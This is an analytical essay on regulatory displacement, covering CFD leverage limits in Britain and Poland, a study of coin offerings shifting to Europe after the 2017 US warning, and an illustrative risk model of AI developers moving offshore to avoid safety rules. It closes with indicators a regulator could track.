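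Britain's regulator valued its CFD protections at between £267 million and £451 million, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA issues warnings to consumers and investors about contracts for differences* (2025). It also warned that social media influencers were promoting unregulated offshore firms. To calculate the net benefit, it would have to subtract any extra losses that customers suffered with those firms, which do not report to the regulator.

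### Poland's looser limits

Poland's financial regulator, the KNF, loosened its leverage limits out of concern about displacement. Its own survey and one by an association of investment firms indicated that "many" Polish clients had opened accounts outside the EU to get higher leverage. Neither ESMA's July 2019 review of the Polish plan nor the KNF's public announcement gives a percentage. A poll by the brokers' association found that half of respondents had considered moving their accounts outside the EU, but considering a move takes much less effort than making one. The association's members also stood to gain from looser limits.

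The KNF created a category of "experienced" retail clients, who could trade major currencies, leading share indices and gold with leverage of 100:1, where ESMA's limits were 30:1 or 20:1. To qualify, a client needed to have made frequent or large CFD trades in at least four quarters of the previous two years, and to have a relevant certificate, training or job. With €1,000 of their own money, these clients could hold a €100,000 position in a major currency pair, compared with €30,000 under the EU limit, so a 0.5% move against them would cost €500 instead of €150.

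ESMA objected because it had seen no evidence that experienced clients lost less money or lost less often. Britain's regulator had looked for such a pattern in its own data and found none. The KNF adopted the exception anyway, two days after ESMA's opinion, and promised to assess the effects within 12 months (KNF, 2019).

The exception helps a client who would otherwise have gone offshore, because a Polish broker must at least ensure that clients cannot lose more than they deposited. It harms a client who would have stayed in Poland under the stricter limit and now takes bigger risks. Whether the exception did more good than harm depends on how many clients are in each group, which the surveys did not measure.

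The exception was still in force in May 2026, according to *"Capital Market Cannot Function Like Gambling," KNF's Adamski Says* (Chmiel, 2026). By then the KNF was reviewing how brokers, including those selling from other EU countries, assess whether clients understand CFDs. It had recently fined XTB a record 20 million zlotys (about $5.5 million), partly because XTB's questionnaires had not properly measured clients' experience. Any exemption for experts has this practical problem, because the seller who checks the customer's expertise also profits from the sale.

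### Coin offerings after the American warning

*Regulatory Migration to Europe*, a study of initial coin offerings, has a better design because it compares several regions before and after one country tightened its stance. It counts the offerings in eight regions each month from 2014 to 2021 and measures how much more Europe's monthly count rose than the average for the other regions after the US warning of July 2017.

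The estimate is about 14 extra offerings a month in Europe, where the average had been 2.6. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 1 to 27.

| | Before July 2017 | From July 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Offerings in Europe | 109 | 1,008 |
| Offerings in the other seven regions | 145 | 1,014 |
| Europe's share | 43% | 50% |

The shift looks smaller when calculated from the totals. If Europe had grown by the same multiple as the rest of the world, it would have had about 762 offerings in the later period. It had 246 more, or between four and five a month. The estimate of 14 is higher because it compares Europe's increase with the average increase of seven regions that had far fewer offerings each. In a worldwide boom, a region that starts with more offerings will usually add more, even if no company moves. The researchers also measured proportional growth and found an extra increase of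 about 32% in Europe, which matches the lower figure.

If offerings had moved from America to Europe, North America should have fallen behind. The researchers made the same calculation for North America and instead found a slight increase of about 1.3 offerings a month. This doesn't rule out a move, because the boom affects that figure too.

Europe was also attracting issuers for reasons other than the US warning. Switzerland published guidance on coin offerings, and Malta and Gibraltar wrote laws to bring in such businesses. Excluding six popular European locations, including these three, lowers the estimate from 14 to 5.7. The study also locates issuers by where their company is registered, when that is known, so an American team with a Swiss company would count as European. The researchers do not claim to have shown that the US warning caused the shift.

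The study is reasonable evidence that Europe gained share in a business that could move very cheaply. It does not measure whether investors lost more or less money as a result.

### When the harm is rare and catastrophic

Losses from binary options add up over thousands of customers, so a ban that stops most of the trade usually prevents most of the harm. But when the risk is an AI catastrophe, one developer that moves offshore can matter more than all those that comply.

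Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that none of them does is 0.99⁵, or 95.1%, so the combined risk is 4.9%. A new safety rule then cuts the risk to 0.2% at four of them, but the fifth moves to a country without the rule.

| Yearly risk at the developer that moves | Combined yearly risk |
|---|---|
| No rule, and nobody moves (1% each) | 4.9% |
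| Rises to 2% | 2.8% |
| Rises to 5% | 5.8% |

The rule reduces the combined risk as long as the fifth developer's risk stays below about 4.1%. Above that, the rule increases the combined risk, even though the other four developers have cut theirs by 80%. Moving doesn't necessarily increase a developer's risk, since its customers or insurers might still insist on the same precautions.

The calculation assumes that the risks are independent, so a catastrophe at one developer is no more or less likely if another has one. In practice, developers use similar methods and may share blind spots. At the opposite extreme, the risks overlap completely, so anything that would cause a catastrophe at a safer developer would also cause one at a riskier developer. The combined risk is then the highest individual risk, which would rise from 1% to 2% in the milder case. A rule that nearly halves the combined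 risk if the risks are independent would therefore double it if they overlap completely. The actual overlap is probably somewhere between these extremes.

Regulators would also learn very little from waiting. If the risks stayed constant for ten years, the chance of seeing no catastrophe would be about 61% without the rule. With the rule, it would be 75% if the fifth developer's risk rose to 2%, and 55% if it rose to 5%. Ten years without a catastrophe is the most likely outcome in all three cases, so it would barely help regulators tell a good rule from a harmful one. ASIC could at least count losses at licensed firms, but an AI regulator would have to rely on signs that appear before a catastrophe.

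### What an AI regulator could track

The indicators in the table are suggestions based on the problems above. All of them can give false signals.

| Indicator | Possible sign of displacement | Other explanations | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | The company that owns a model moves to a country without the rule | Tax, a merger or pressure from investors | A company that stays put but trains its models abroad |
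| Place of training | A growing share of training takes place abroad | Cheaper electricity or a shortage of chips at home | Training on computers rented in another company's name |
| Place of inference | Servers abroad begin to handle local users' requests | Lack of capacity, or a general reorganisation of data centres | Downloaded models on private computers |
| Release gaps | A model comes out later at home than abroad, or not at all | Translation, a staged launch or a commercial dispute | Models that a company uses only internally |
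| Customer complaints | Complaints shift from known companies to unknown foreign ones | Publicity, or an easier complaints form | Victims who do not know whom to blame, and disasters that have not happened |

A frontier developer's legal seat is the easiest of these to check but probably the least informative, because the developer could change its registration without moving its staff or chips, or move them and keep its registration. The locations of training and inference are better evidence of where the work happens, but a regulator needs reports from cloud providers as well as developers to check them.

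A gap between release dates is easy to see, but it may not show whether a rule stopped an activity or moved it. If a company withholds a model from Europe, Europeans may go without it, which is withdrawal, or reach it through a foreign reseller, which is displacement. The regulator would need to know how many people use resellers, and the developer may be able to tell from its payment records.

A regulator should start collecting these figures before a rule takes effect, because companies may start moving as soon as they expect it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and until then the state can record where the developers it will regulate train and run their models. It could also collect the same figures for developers just below the Act's $500 million revenue threshold. If companies on both sides of the threshold move their training abroad at the same rate, electricity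 prices are a more likely cause than the law. The comparison would be rough, because there are few such companies and the smaller ones may expect to cross the threshold soon.

The indicators mostly help to estimate *d*, the share of activity that moves. To estimate *m*, a regulator has to find out whether a developer that has moved still tests its models for dangerous capabilities, lets outsiders examine them, protects the weights from theft and reports its accidents. A developer that still does all this after moving may have escaped the law without adding much risk. One that moves only a small research team, but stops testing its most capable model, could be far more dangerous than its share of the industry suggests.
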